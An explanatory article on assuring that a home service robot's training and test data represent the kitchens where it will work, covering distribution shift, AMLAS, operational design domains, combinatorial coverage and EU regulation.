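# Checking that a service robot's training and test data match the places where it will work

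## What it means for a robot's data to match its place of use

A service robot does useful tasks for people outside industrial production, such as vacuuming a living room, carrying linen through a hospital or guiding customers around a shop. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), the international standard for the field's terms, lists serving items, cooking and cleaning among the tasks of such robots in personal use. *World Robotics*, published by the industry's trade body, the International Federation of Robotics, distinguishes professional service robots, which need a trained operator, from consumer robots, which anybody can set up and run. A layperson who unpacks a consumer robot is unlikely to check whether the room resembles the rooms its makers had in mind, so the makers have to check beforehand.

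The match between a robot's data and its place of use matters because many newer robots learn their behaviour from data. These robots are examples of embodied AI, meaning AI systems that sense and act in the physical world through a body. A robot's policy is the learned program that turns what it senses into what it does. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) writes a policy as $\pi(a \mid o^n, l)$: given one or more camera images $o$ and an instruction $l$ in words, it returns a probability for each possible action $a$. Engineers commonly fit such a policy to demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing the task under human control. These policies work well within the range of their recordings, but Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, note that the scale and diversity of the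 recordings limit how far the policies generalize.

### A robot that tidies kitchens

A hypothetical robot tidies kitchens in private homes. It puts dishes away, wipes the counter and leaves alone anything outside those tasks. Ten factors vary between kitchens and could plausibly affect how well it works.

| Factor | How it varies between homes | What it changes for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | daylight, a dim lamp, glare from a window | the picture |
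| Surfaces | colour and pattern of worktops and cupboards | the picture |
| Floor | tile, carpet, a loose rug, a wet patch | the picture and the right action |
| Layout | counter height, narrow passages, door swing | the picture and the right action |
| Kitchenware | size and shape of the things to put away | the picture and the right action |
| Clutter | post, toys and food that are no part of the task | the picture and the right action |
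| Children | absent, at the table, underfoot | the picture and the right action |
| Pets | none, a sleeping cat, a dog after scraps | the picture and the right action |
| Hidden properties | weight, fragility, slipperiness | the right action only |
| House rules | where things belong, how people word a request | the right action, sometimes the instruction |

The right-hand column borrows from Gao and colleagues, who sort changes by whether they alter the image, the instruction or the behaviour that an expert would show. Their table includes lighting, surface texture, clutter, surface height and object mass. It has no entry for people or animals moving about, which a table for home robots needs. According to *Applying Learning-from-observation to household service robots* (2023), a traditional industrial setting contains only the objects the task needs, whereas a home is full of unrelated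 things and people walking past. Camera position is not among the ten because it is a property of the robot, not the kitchen.

### Two sets of data, two kinds of damage

Engineers fit a robot's policy to training data, then measure the finished policy on test data. A mismatch between the data and real kitchens does different harm at each stage. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) describe both harms in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, which covers the networks that interpret a car's camera images. If the training data differ from the conditions of use, the network may never learn the features that matter there. If the test data differ from those conditions, nobody can accurately estimate how the network will perform in use, and the wrong estimate stays hidden until somebody examines the network's behaviour under those conditions. The testing fault is arguably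 more dangerous because it can make a bad robot look good, when a sound test would have caught the problem before anyone sold the robot.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows the testing fault with simple arithmetic. An image classifier recognizes cats correctly 95% of the time and dogs 85% of the time. One tester picks 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%. Another picks 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is 90.7%. Both testers worked carefully on the same classifier. The general formula is

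$$A = \sum_i w_i\, a_i ,$$

where $a_i$ is the success rate in condition $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of real use that condition $i$ makes up. Now suppose that the kitchen robot succeeds in 95% of runs in clear kitchens and 60% in cluttered ones. A test with nine clear kitchens in every ten gives 91.5%. If seven in ten of the customers' kitchens are cluttered, the customers get 70.5%.

Two properties of a data set follow from the formula. Coverage is the share of the listed conditions, or combinations of them, that appear in the data. Representativeness is how closely the proportions of those conditions match the proportions expected in use. Both of Wiesbrock's testers had data with full coverage but poor representativeness. They could have corrected their figures afterwards by weighting the results for cats and dogs by each animal's true share. That works only when somebody knows the true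 shares, and it cannot supply a success rate for a condition that no test included.

Abrecht and colleagues note that a rare event with severe consequences can matter as much to safety as a frequent one with mild consequences. An engineer may therefore have good reason to include toddlers near hot pans in a test far more often than the robot would encounter them in use. This does no harm as long as the engineer reports those runs separately or weights them to match their real frequency.

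Test data must also be independent of training data. Abrecht and colleagues warn of leakage, where nearly identical images from one recording end up in both sets and make the test too easy. Cityscapes, a collection of street images, avoids this by assigning each city to one set only. The equivalent for a kitchen robot is to assign each home to one set only, since two videos of the same kitchen on different days show the same counter and cupboards.

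Recent work has made test data somewhat more important relative to training data. Yao and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model with no robot-specific training, steer a simulated robot using one annotated demonstration per task. It succeeded in 46.7% of trials, against 41.4% for a well-known policy trained on robot demonstrations, and its success rate varied less than that of any compared policy across unseen objects, unseen backgrounds and reworded instructions. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the same model ranked above all 40 public robot policies on a different simulated benchmark, though with a success rate of only 22.48%. A company that builds a robot on such a model did not choose the model's training data and probably cannot inspect them, but it can still choose where to test the robot.

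### Describing the target

Data can resemble a target only if there is a target to compare them with. The real one is the deployment distribution: the situations a robot meets in real use, together with how often each occurs. Before the robot is on sale this distribution does not yet exist, and afterwards its makers see only samples of it. They work instead from an environment model, an explicit description of the places, objects, people and conditions they expect the robot to meet. (The term has a second, more common meaning in robotics. *Environment Modeling for Service Robots From a Task Execution Perspective* (2025) uses it for the map by which a robot finds its way and locates objects. Such a map describes one home, whereas an environment model in the sense needed here describes the whole range of homes.)

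A related idea from the car industry is the operational design domain (ODD), the written set of conditions under which a system is designed to work. The industry's standard definition, which Abrecht and colleagues quote, includes restrictions on environment, geography and time of day. Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Systems on a Leash* extends the idea to rail transport, logistics and mobile robots. An ODD for the kitchen robot might require a level floor and rule out rugs above a certain thickness.

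A robot's operational design domain (ODD) differs from its deployment distribution in two ways. First, customers can use the robot outside the boundary its maker set. If the ODD excludes thick rugs and a family owns one, test data that fit the ODD perfectly will not show how the robot behaves on it. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) separates the conditions in which a vehicle is to operate from those in which it is capable of operating, and *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines the ODD as a subset of a wider operational domain. Second, an ODD normally does not specify how often each condition occurs. It may permit both dim and bright kitchens without indicating how many are dim.

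Wiesbrock proposes attaching probabilities to the description. The share of each condition is specified separately, the main dependencies between conditions are added, and an algorithm then computes the probability of each combination. The dependencies are needed because some conditions tend to occur together. For example, homes with toddlers also tend to have plastic cups and toys on the floor.

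Narrowing the ODD until it is easy to describe can exclude the ordinary conditions of a home. In an IEEE Spectrum interview, reposted by Robotics Center as *Home robot safety is all about relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee argues that a humanoid that is safe only in standardized rooms with healthy adults is not really a domestic robot. Lee considers children, visitors, pets and clutter the baseline in a home, not edge cases.

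### Situations and sensor readings

So far "data" has referred to kitchens, but the input to a robot's policy is pixels. Abrecht and colleagues therefore distinguish two distributions. The first is over situations, described in terms people use, such as weather, road features and traffic participants for a car, or rooms, objects and people for a kitchen robot. The second is over the sensor readings those situations produce, so it depends on the sensor as well as the world.

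The situations a robot meets can change while its images stay nearly the same, and the reverse can also happen, so checking one distribution is no substitute for checking the other. If the maker switches to a cheaper camera, every image will differ even though the kitchens are the same, and a list of kitchens visited will not reveal the change. If a carton on the counter is full where the training cartons were empty, the gripper has to handle more weight, but the image may be identical, in which case comparing images will not reveal the difference.

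Abrecht and colleagues argue that any description of the situations a robot will meet is coarse, because the possible combinations at the pixel level are practically infinite. They recommend using the description to decide where to record, and relying on varied real recordings to capture the details nobody listed. For a kitchen robot, this favours filming in many actual homes over changing the look of one laboratory kitchen many times.

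### How the data and the home come to differ

Distribution shift is any difference between the situations in the data and those the robot meets in use. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard kinds, using a home robot arm as one example. Here, $x$ stands for what the robot senses and $y$ for the correct response.

The distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, may change while the correct response to each input, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a pan on a sofa. A policy trained in kitchens may have learned to identify cookware partly by the kitchen behind it, and so fail to recognize the pan, which still belongs in the cupboard. A lower counter is also a covariate shift. The arm has to move differently, but the image shows the counter's height,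 so the correct response to that image is the same as before.

In label shift, the frequency of each label, $p(y)$, changes, but the appearance of objects with that label, $p(x \mid y)$, does not. For example, the training homes may have had mostly glasses to put away, while a home with small children has mostly plastic cups. The cups look the same as they did in training, but a policy that classifies unclear images as glasses, because that was usually right, will now be wrong more often.

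The correct response may also change while the input stays the same, which is called concept shift. One family hangs its pans on hooks and another keeps them in a drawer, so the same image calls for two different actions. Sinha and colleagues mention unobserved features as a cause, as in the example of the full carton. Collecting more images of counters is a natural way to address the pan on the sofa, but it does not help here. The robot needs another source of information, such as an instruction from the family or a force sensor in the wrist.

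The robot itself causes the remaining shift. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how this happens with policies that imitate demonstrations. A small error takes the robot into a state that the demonstrator rarely or never visited. The policy is less accurate there, so further errors become more likely, and each one takes the robot further from its training data. In the kitchen, the gripper closes a centimetre too high, and the mug tips over and spills coffee. No demonstrator spilled coffee, so the policy has no example of what to do next.

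Suppose that a policy chooses wrongly once in a hundred decisions on images from the demonstrations, and that a tidying run takes 200 decisions. Even if the errors were independent, 87% of runs would contain at least one, without counting any further errors these cause. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) reports that practitioners often see a dramatic gap between a policy's error on held-out recordings and its performance when it is in control. The paper attributes this gap to feedback, because the policy's decisions help to determine its next inputs. An established remedy is to ask a demonstrator repeatedly for the right action in the states the robot reaches. This is laborious, but Spencer and colleagues show that a simulator can replace the demonstrator for a broad class of problems. The analysis by Abrecht and colleagues covers only perception,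 so it leaves out this feedback. A robot that acts therefore has to be tested with its policy in control, even when the test kitchens are perfectly representative.

A failure also does not prove that there was a shift. Sinha and colleagues point out that a model can do badly on rare inputs even when its training data and the data it receives in use come from the same distribution, because the finite training set contained too few such inputs.

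### Three claims to support

Saying that the kitchen robot's data match its place of use involves three claims, each of which needs different evidence: its makers have described the homes where it will work, the data resemble those homes, and performance measured on the data carries over to real homes.

The relevant evidence for the description is the written operational design domain (ODD), the assurance documents that accompany it, and studies of real homes. The studies are needed to find out how many kitchens have rugs, dogs or dim lamps. Without that knowledge, even a careful document is based on guesses about customers' homes.

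Engineers can compare the data with the place of use by looking at either the situations the robot meets or its sensor readings. In assurance methods such as AMLAS, they compare the data with the written description of the place, condition by condition. For the readings, they can use a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution, usually by measuring a formal distance between them. They can also use statistical theory to estimate the missing mass, the probability that the next situation is of a type never seen in the data.

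Similarity between training kitchens and customers' kitchens does not by itself show that a robot will perform as well in both. Different wallpaper may have no effect on the robot, and even when the kitchens match on all ten factors, the robot may still fail because of coffee it spilled itself. Controlled experiments change one factor at a time and measure how much performance drops. Zero-shot trials, which take place in homes that supplied no training data, measure the drop directly, but only in a few homes. Simulation can cover many more homes, but its usefulness depends on how closely the simulated kitchens resemble real ones. Records from robots already in use provide evidence on all three claims, but they are available only after customers have started using the robot.

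## Assurance methods that check data against a written description of the environment

Standards and regulations for nuclear power, medical devices and air traffic control require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For ordinary software, part of the evidence comes from comparing the program with a detailed specification. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that machine learning typically replaces this specification with representative data. Engineers making a safety case for a learned component therefore need a specification for the data and a way to show that the data meet it.

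AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), developed at the University of York, is a method for building a safety case for a machine learning component. In its six stages, engineers define what the component has to do safely, turn that into requirements for machine learning, assemble the data, train a model, verify it, and check it again inside the finished system. At each stage they fill in a template argument, and the completed templates form the safety case.

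The method mainly covers conventional components, such as image classifiers, that learn from labelled examples before deployment. A policy fitted to demonstrations is similar, since each recorded image comes with the action the demonstrator took. The method suits a robot built on a large general-purpose model less well, because Paterson and colleagues exclude generative models and because the robot's maker could apply the data stage only to data it gathers itself.

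### From safety requirements to data requirements

Paterson and colleagues illustrate AMLAS with an invented example, a component that detects stop signs for a self-driving car in the UK. The safety requirement is that it correctly detect a stop sign in 95% of the video frames in which one is within 80 metres on the car's route. The engineers translate this into a machine learning requirement that the detector achieve a mean average precision (a combined score for finding, classifying and locating objects) of at least 0.90. It must reach that score across a list of conditions covering rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage to the sign and objects in front of it. Domain experts help set the range of each condition, and each has three or four levels. The engineers will check the data against this list, which serves as the written description of the environment.

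The data stage begins with four kinds of data requirements. *Relevance* is how closely the data resemble the operating environment, including the system's own hardware. *Completeness* is how fully the data cover the listed conditions. *Accuracy* concerns errors from measurement, processing and labelling, and *balance* concerns the number of samples in each class. The table gives the stop-sign requirements and possible equivalents for the kitchen robot.

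| Property | Stop-sign detector | Kitchen robot |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images resemble those from the car's camera, and all signs are ones found on UK roads | Images resemble those from the robot's camera, at its height, in homes in the countries of sale |
| Completeness | Samples represent each viable combination of the listed conditions | Samples represent each viable pair of conditions |
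| Accuracy | Each box encloses the whole stop sign, even if something hides part of it | Each box encloses the whole child, even if a table hides part of the child |
| Balance | Every sign in the Highway Code has the same number of samples | Adults, children and pets have the same number of samples |

The four properties come from an earlier survey, *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019). Two of them, completeness and balance, are easy to confuse. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* explains that balance concerns the data set in the abstract, whereas completeness concerns the data set in relation to the intended operating domain. An engineer can check balance by counting samples, without knowing anything about homes. Five thousand images each of adults, children and pets are balanced even if a photographer took them all in one sunny studio. To find out that they are incomplete,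 the engineer has to compare them with a description of homes that includes dim lamps and cluttered floors.

Data can meet all of these requirements without matching the proportions expected in use. Drivers pass some signs far more often than others, but the balance requirement for the stop-sign detector calls for equal numbers of each. None of the other requirements in the example covers frequency.

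### Generating the data, checking them and making the argument

The engineers next produce three separate data sets. They train and tune models on the development data and compare candidate models on the internal test data. A model is tested on the verification data only after the engineers consider it fit for release. Paterson and colleagues want other people to collect and manage the verification data. For the kitchen robot, a separate team could film in homes that the developers have never seen. The engineers also keep a log of where the data came from and how they processed or supplemented it.

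The engineers then compare the data with each requirement and record the result. In the stop-sign example, they find several problems. The images came from a different camera, which they accept because its resolution is identical and its performance comparable. The images also came from Germany, so they remove signs that UK roads do not have. Several wildlife warning signs have too few samples, so they merge them into one class. Too few images show heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones.

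These repairs do more to meet the written requirements than to make the data resemble British roads. Removing German signs still leaves German streets, where traffic drives on the right. Merging the wildlife signs makes the classes more balanced, but the detector can no longer distinguish one animal warning from another. Synthetic rain helps only as far as the detector responds to it as it would to real rain. The completeness requirement is also much stricter than the check the paper describes. Three conditions with four levels and three with three levels give 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations for each type of sign, while the reported shortage concerns one level of one condition. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that completeness is difficult in open settings because there are so many combinations.

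In the final step, the engineers fill in the argument. Its main claim is that the data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient. This rests on two other claims, that the requirements are good enough to produce a safe model and that the data satisfy them. A justification report, which may need expert review and statistical analysis, supports the first, and the results of the check support the second.

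An auditor can verify much of the claim about the data by counting. If the kitchen robot's description includes five kinds of lighting, the auditor can look for all five in the data. Counting can't show whether the description contains the right ten factors, because that depends on what homes are like. The University of York's *Sufficiency of training data*, part of its guidance on robots and other autonomous systems, sets the objective that training data be "sufficiently representative" of the operating environment and scenarios. It gives no threshold for "sufficiently", so each maker has to choose and defend its own.

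### Test conditions in the proportions expected in use

A French working group of engineers from the railway company SNCF, the aerospace firms Safran and Thales, and the car supplier Continental wrote *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020). It recommends that developers first define the operational design domain (ODD) and the variables that characterize it, such as time of day and brightness. Developers should then be able to trace both training and test data to that ODD. For a kitchen robot, each recording would carry labels for lighting, floor, clutter and other conditions, so that anyone could find the recordings behind a claim about dim kitchens.

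The working group also addresses the chain of equipment that turns a scene into data. Developers should collect data with a chain as close as possible to the one in the finished product, estimate the effect of any difference, and validate the complete system on data from the actual chain. A maker that filmed kitchens with a phone held at head height would have to work out what changes when the robot's camera looks up at the counter from below. The chain can also change after the sale, for instance if the maker fits a different sensor, so Cappi and colleagues ask users to keep checking that the sensors match.

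Training data need not be strictly representative. Developers may include difficult or critical situations, such as an aircraft's take-off and landing, more often than they occur in use. However, test data used to evaluate operational performance must contain the different conditions in the proportions expected in use.

This differs from AMLAS. Paterson and colleagues write that verification data need not be balanced or complete, and tends to over-represent realistic cases that are likely to cause trouble. In the stop-sign example, the engineers add images at the extremes of each condition and combinations that human drivers find hard. They also increase the fog until the detector's score falls below 0.90, and compare that fog level with what they expect in normal operation.

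A test meant to find failures should concentrate on hard cases, whereas a test meant to estimate the failure rate needs hard and easy cases in the same proportions as in ordinary use. A deliberately hard test errs on the safe side only if hard cases are more common in the test than in use. In the earlier example of clear and cluttered kitchens, testers who regard clutter as a special difficulty might make half of their verification kitchens cluttered. They would measure a success rate of 77.5%, higher than the 70.5% that customers get, because more than half of customers' kitchens are cluttered.

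### Counting combinations of conditions

Suppose each of the kitchen robot's ten factors has five levels. Lighting, for instance, might be daylight, bright lamps, a dim lamp, glare or near darkness. That gives $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ combinations. Filming one a minute, day and night, would take more than 18 years.

Software testers have the same problem with programs that take many inputs, and they commonly test smaller combinations of them instead. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites empirical studies in which testing two to four inputs at a time could find more than 90% of software failures. A pairwise covering array is a set of tests that includes every possible pair of levels at least once. Here is one for three kitchen factors with two levels each.

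| Scene | Lighting | Floor | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bright | tile | clear |
| 2 | bright | rug | cluttered |
| 3 | dim | tile | cluttered |
| 4 | dim | rug | clear |

These four of the eight possible kitchens contain all twelve pairs. For example, dim light appears with both tile and rug, and rug appears with both a clear counter and a cluttered one. The reduction is larger with more factors and levels. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example with 36 combinations, two of them impossible, in which nine tests cover every valid pair.

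Ten factors form 45 pairs. Each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of levels, so there are 45 × 25 = 1,125 combinations to cover. A recorded scene has one level of every factor, so it covers 45 combinations. A complete set therefore needs at least 1,125 / 45 = 25 scenes.

Covering every pair takes more than 25 scenes, because 25 would be enough only if no pair appeared twice. Each level would then appear in exactly five scenes, so any given scene would share its lighting with four others, its floor with four others, and so on for all ten factors. These groups of four could not overlap, since a scene in two of them would repeat a pair. They would therefore need 10 × 4 = 40 other scenes, and there are only 24. A few dozen planned scenes are still far more manageable than nearly ten million.

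Unplanned filming needs more scenes to cover the same share of pairs. If each scene's levels were random and equally likely, $n$ scenes would on average cover a share $1 - (24/25)^n$ of the pairs, which is 64% after 25 scenes and 98% after 100. Coverage from filming in real homes would probably be lower because some levels are rare, and a pair of rare levels is usually rarer still.

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) adapts these ideas to data sets. Let $D^t$ be the set of combinations of $t$ levels that appear in the data $D$, and $U^t$ the set of all valid ones. The combinatorial coverage is

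$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|} .$$

If the kitchen robot's training recordings contain 900 of the 1,125 pairs, their pairwise coverage is 80%. Any impossible pairs, such as window glare in a kitchen without a window, do not count towards the total.

A companion measure compares two data sets directly. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) defines the set difference coverage of data $B$ relative to data $A$, which equals

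$$1 - \frac{|A^t \cap B^t|}{|B^t|} ,$$

the share of the combinations in $B$ that never appear in $A$. Suppose that the test homes contain 400 pairs, 60 of which are absent from the training data. The measure is 60/400 = 0.15. A value of 0 would mean that the test included no new pair, and a value of 1 that every pair was new. With recordings from customers' homes as $B$, the same formula gives the share of their pairs that the training data lacked. It needs no list of everything possible, but somebody still has to label both sets with the same factors.

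### What full pair coverage leaves out

No scene in the four-scene table combines dim light, a rug and a cluttered counter. If the robot trips only when all three coincide, the tests will miss the fault. Engineers could also cover triples, but the kitchen robot's ten factors have 15,000 triples of levels, which take at least 125 scenes to cover. Small combinations reveal most failures in conventional software, but this may not hold for learned policies. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* suggests that a neural network may be sensitive to a particular combination of object properties because of the network's training data or structure.

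A coverage figure also depends on the list of factors. Suppose a maker has recorded all 1,125 pairs and then realizes that steam from a boiling pan can fog the camera. Steam becomes an eleventh factor with five levels, which adds 250 pairs. All the existing scenes were free of steam, so they contain only 50 of the new pairs. Coverage falls from 100% to 1,175/1,375, or 85%, although the recordings have not changed. Nobody can be sure that a list of factors for private homes is complete, and the coverage figure does not show whether a factor is missing.

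Each level, such as "rug", also covers many different things. A single laboratory kitchen with one rug, one dog and an adjustable lamp could supply every pair on a list, even though customers own thousands of kinds of rug. Full coverage shows that the maker recorded a rug under every kind of lighting on the list, but it is weak evidence about rugs in general.

Finally, coverage does not measure how often each situation occurs. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) selected labelled images to cover combinations of two, three and four properties. The resulting test sets were spread roughly evenly over the listed categories, and they resembled the training data less as the combinations included more properties. For the kitchen robot, an even spread puts a dog after scraps in one scene in five, however rarely that happens in customers' homes. A success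 rate that isn't weighted by frequency can therefore be misleading, as it was for the two testers with cats and dogs.

One remedy is to check coverage and proportions separately. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) does this for aircraft data. It divides the range of each variable into bins and requires at least one sample in every bin. This guarantees that the data span the range, but not that the frequencies are reliable. It therefore adds measures such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much one distribution differs from another, and concludes that no single measure is sufficient. The comparison also depends on the assumed target distribution. The data failed on two altitude variables partly because the target was a broad bell curve, whereas real encounters cluster at small differences in altitude. The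 study recommends replacing such assumptions with records of real flights, and a maker of kitchen robots would need comparable records of kitchens.

### What laws and standards require

European law is due to make some of these checks compulsory. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the training, validation and testing data of high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The data must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where people will use the system. A maker that filmed only large suburban kitchens would struggle to meet this requirement for a robot sold to people in small city flats.

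Article 10 does not yet apply, and it will apply to most robots only indirectly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The same law exempted machinery from direct application of these rules, to avoid overlap with the EU's Machinery Regulation. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act, including Article 10, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Their wording will determine exactly what makers of robots that count as machinery must show about their data.

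The Machinery Regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive, according to Murphy (2026) in *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*. The first data requirements modelled on Article 10 could therefore follow about a year and a half later.

Those requirements will cover only high-risk AI, which for machinery means AI that is a safety component or is itself the machine. The European Union has narrowed the definition of a safety component to systems that their provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes systems that serve only convenience or performance. In the kitchen robot, a component that detects children and stops the arm would probably count, while one that decides which cupboard a cup belongs in probably would not. A single policy that does both is harder to classify.

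The main international safety standard for these robots is ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition covers personal care robots. A second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, extends to commercial use but not to industrial or medical robots. In mid-2026 ISO listed it as a final draft awaiting approval, although Intertek, a testing company, already calls it EN ISO 13482:2026 in its webinar *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*. ISO's summary of the new edition emphasizes physical contact between people and robots, and the reliability of the robot's protective functions (functional safety).

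The ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for machine learning, which began to appear in 2024, includes measures of relevance, balance and representativeness. It applies to any industry, so it cannot specify which features of a kitchen matter. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on the safety of AI in road vehicles, is more specialized and covers data sets as part of the development process. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

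### Records of compliance and measurements of performance

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating records that a company followed rules like these as measurements of how well its system works. The paper's evidence comes from self-driving cars in the United States. Companies testing cars in California reported how often the automated system disengaged and how far the cars had driven. The companies chose different vehicles, routes and test strategies, so a lower disengagement rate does not prove that a car is safer. Federal crash reports have a similar problem, because a company whose cars drive more miles has more opportunities for crashes.

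Lin and colleagues consider studies that account for distance stronger evidence. One such study compared crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars over 7.14 million miles with benchmarks for human drivers. The result still depends on whether the human drivers faced similar roads and conditions. Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators start with the claim they want to support, then state what they will measure, how many opportunities for failure there were, where the result applies, how the data were produced and what they are comparing the system with.

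The paper is about comparing systems, and notes that safety cases instead argue that a single system is acceptable. It does not examine documents about training data, but its warning applies well to coverage figures. For example, two makers of kitchen robots might have identical recordings. One lists ten factors and reports 100% coverage, while the other also lists steam and reports 85%. A buyer who treated coverage as a score would prefer the maker with the poorer description of kitchens, and would still not know from either figure how often each robot breaks a cup.

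AMLAS partly answers this criticism. Paterson and colleagues maintain that a safety claim holds only for a particular system in a particular environment, and their templates put that context and the main assumptions beside the claims. They do not expect test data to cover every situation in most real systems, and they require separate evidence of performance from the verification stage. Readers of the whole argument should therefore not mistake a coverage figure for a success rate, but the company removes this safeguard if it publishes only the percentage.

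The written description remains the weak point of these methods. Paterson and colleagues say that describing an environment completely is particularly challenging in open settings, and that researchers are still working on ways to assure that an ODD is complete. They suggest that domain experts review the requirements, or that engineers simulate a system that meets them and observe the outcome. For the kitchen robot, both checks depend on how much the experts or engineers already know about people's homes, because a simulation would also need a list of what kitchens contain.

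## Why homes and other open settings resist description

An engineer describing roads for a self-driving car can start with a published standard. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* cites two, the British PAS 1883 (2020) and the international ISO 34503 (2023). Homes have no agreed equivalent. An environment model for homes is hard to write because they differ from one another, their contents change, people and animals react to the robot, users make requests nobody planned for, and danger often comes from how ordinary objects are connected.

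### Differences of region, income and culture

Homes meet the same need in different ways. People sleep on beds in some countries, on charpais in Nepal and on straw mats in Malawi. Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Culture Affordance Atlas*, their study of Dollar Street, a collection of 38,479 photographs of household objects and activities from 63 countries. The households' monthly incomes ranged from about $27 to $19,671, adjusted for purchasing power.

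One label can cover very different objects. Dollar Street files clay pots and cooler boxes under "refrigerator", and in an automated check, an average of 38% of the images under a topic showed some other object. If the kitchen robot's description lists only "refrigerator", its makers may never test it on a clay pot, which has no door to open. One object can also have several uses. Charcoal heats a stove in a photograph from Togo and cleans teeth in one from Malawi, so a tidying robot would have to put charcoal in different places in the two homes.

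Nwatu and colleagues looked for the 100 objects that appeared least often in their relabelled collection in the class lists of well-known image data sets. ImageNet's 1,000 classes included 8 of them, COCO's 80 classes included 2, and the nearly 20,000 classes of Open Images included 61. A robot maker that took the objects for its environment model from ImageNet's list would therefore leave out 92 of the 100. The pictures in a data set can still show objects that its class list doesn't name, and a model trained on captioned images from the web may recognize a calabash even though ImageNet has no class for it.

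Better vision models may not close the performance gap between richer and poorer homes. *STAMP* (2026) proposes a way to predict how well such models perform on unfamiliar data and tests it on 1,600 Dollar Street images. The models this method ranked highest did better at every income level, but they gained more percentage points in richer homes.

### Contents that change every day

*Environment Modeling for Service Robots From a Task Execution Perspective* points out that most objects in a home are movable, that walls do not always separate one area from another, and that residents cause further changes. A list of the objects on a kitchen counter, for example, can go out of date within hours.

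Some changes leave no visible trace. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, a position paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) imagine a robot that wipes up washable paint with a dark cloth. Another request interrupts it while it is rinsing the cloth, and later somebody asks it to wipe a light-coloured chair. The folded cloth looks the same whether or not it still holds paint, so the right action depends on what happened earlier. An environment model that lists only objects and their positions cannot record that history.

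Robots often change their own surroundings. García, Strüber and colleagues (2020), in *Robotics Software Engineering*, surveyed service robot developers. One respondent said that robots alter their environment by acting in it, and that covering all the resulting cases might be intractable.

### People and animals that react

However many kitchens a maker films before building a robot, the footage will not show how people and animals behave around it. A toddler may follow the robot, and a dog may bark at it or hide. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (2026) notes that brief encounters with robots in public places can lead to unexpected behaviour. People may also find a robot unpredictable because it is new to them or gives no sign of what it is about to do.

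The situations a robot meets in deployment depend partly on its own policy, because people respond to what it does. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) describes a field study of how passers-by respond to a robot that is unsure what to do. The researchers put a leafy puddle in the robot's path on a university campus. It was safe to cross, but reflections could confuse the robot's vision. They ran the robot for 15.5 hours in three places. At two of them most people were on their way somewhere, and at the third they were more likely to linger and talk. Nobody could have recorded these encounters without putting a hesitant robot on the path. Similarly, in a home, a software update that makes the robot bolder may also change how the family behaves around it.

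Small differences in what a person does can change what the robot should do. Tsai and colleagues consider a robot that is carrying water when someone steps in front of it. They cite an experiment in which a robot arm stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilted the water by 22.3 degrees and spilled it. When the controller accounted for the liquid's motion, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and tilted the water by only 5.3 degrees. The gentler stop protects the person from both the robot and the water only if it begins earlier, and how early depends on the person's movements as well as on the load.

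### Requests the maker did not foresee

A robot that can put cups away may also be able to pick up fruit, so a parent may ask it to give blueberries to a one-year-old. Whole blueberries are a choking hazard at that age. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, use this case to illustrate dangers that a robot cannot easily infer from the shapes and positions of objects. They expect ordinary users to trigger unsafe behaviour by accident, through requests that the designers did not anticipate.

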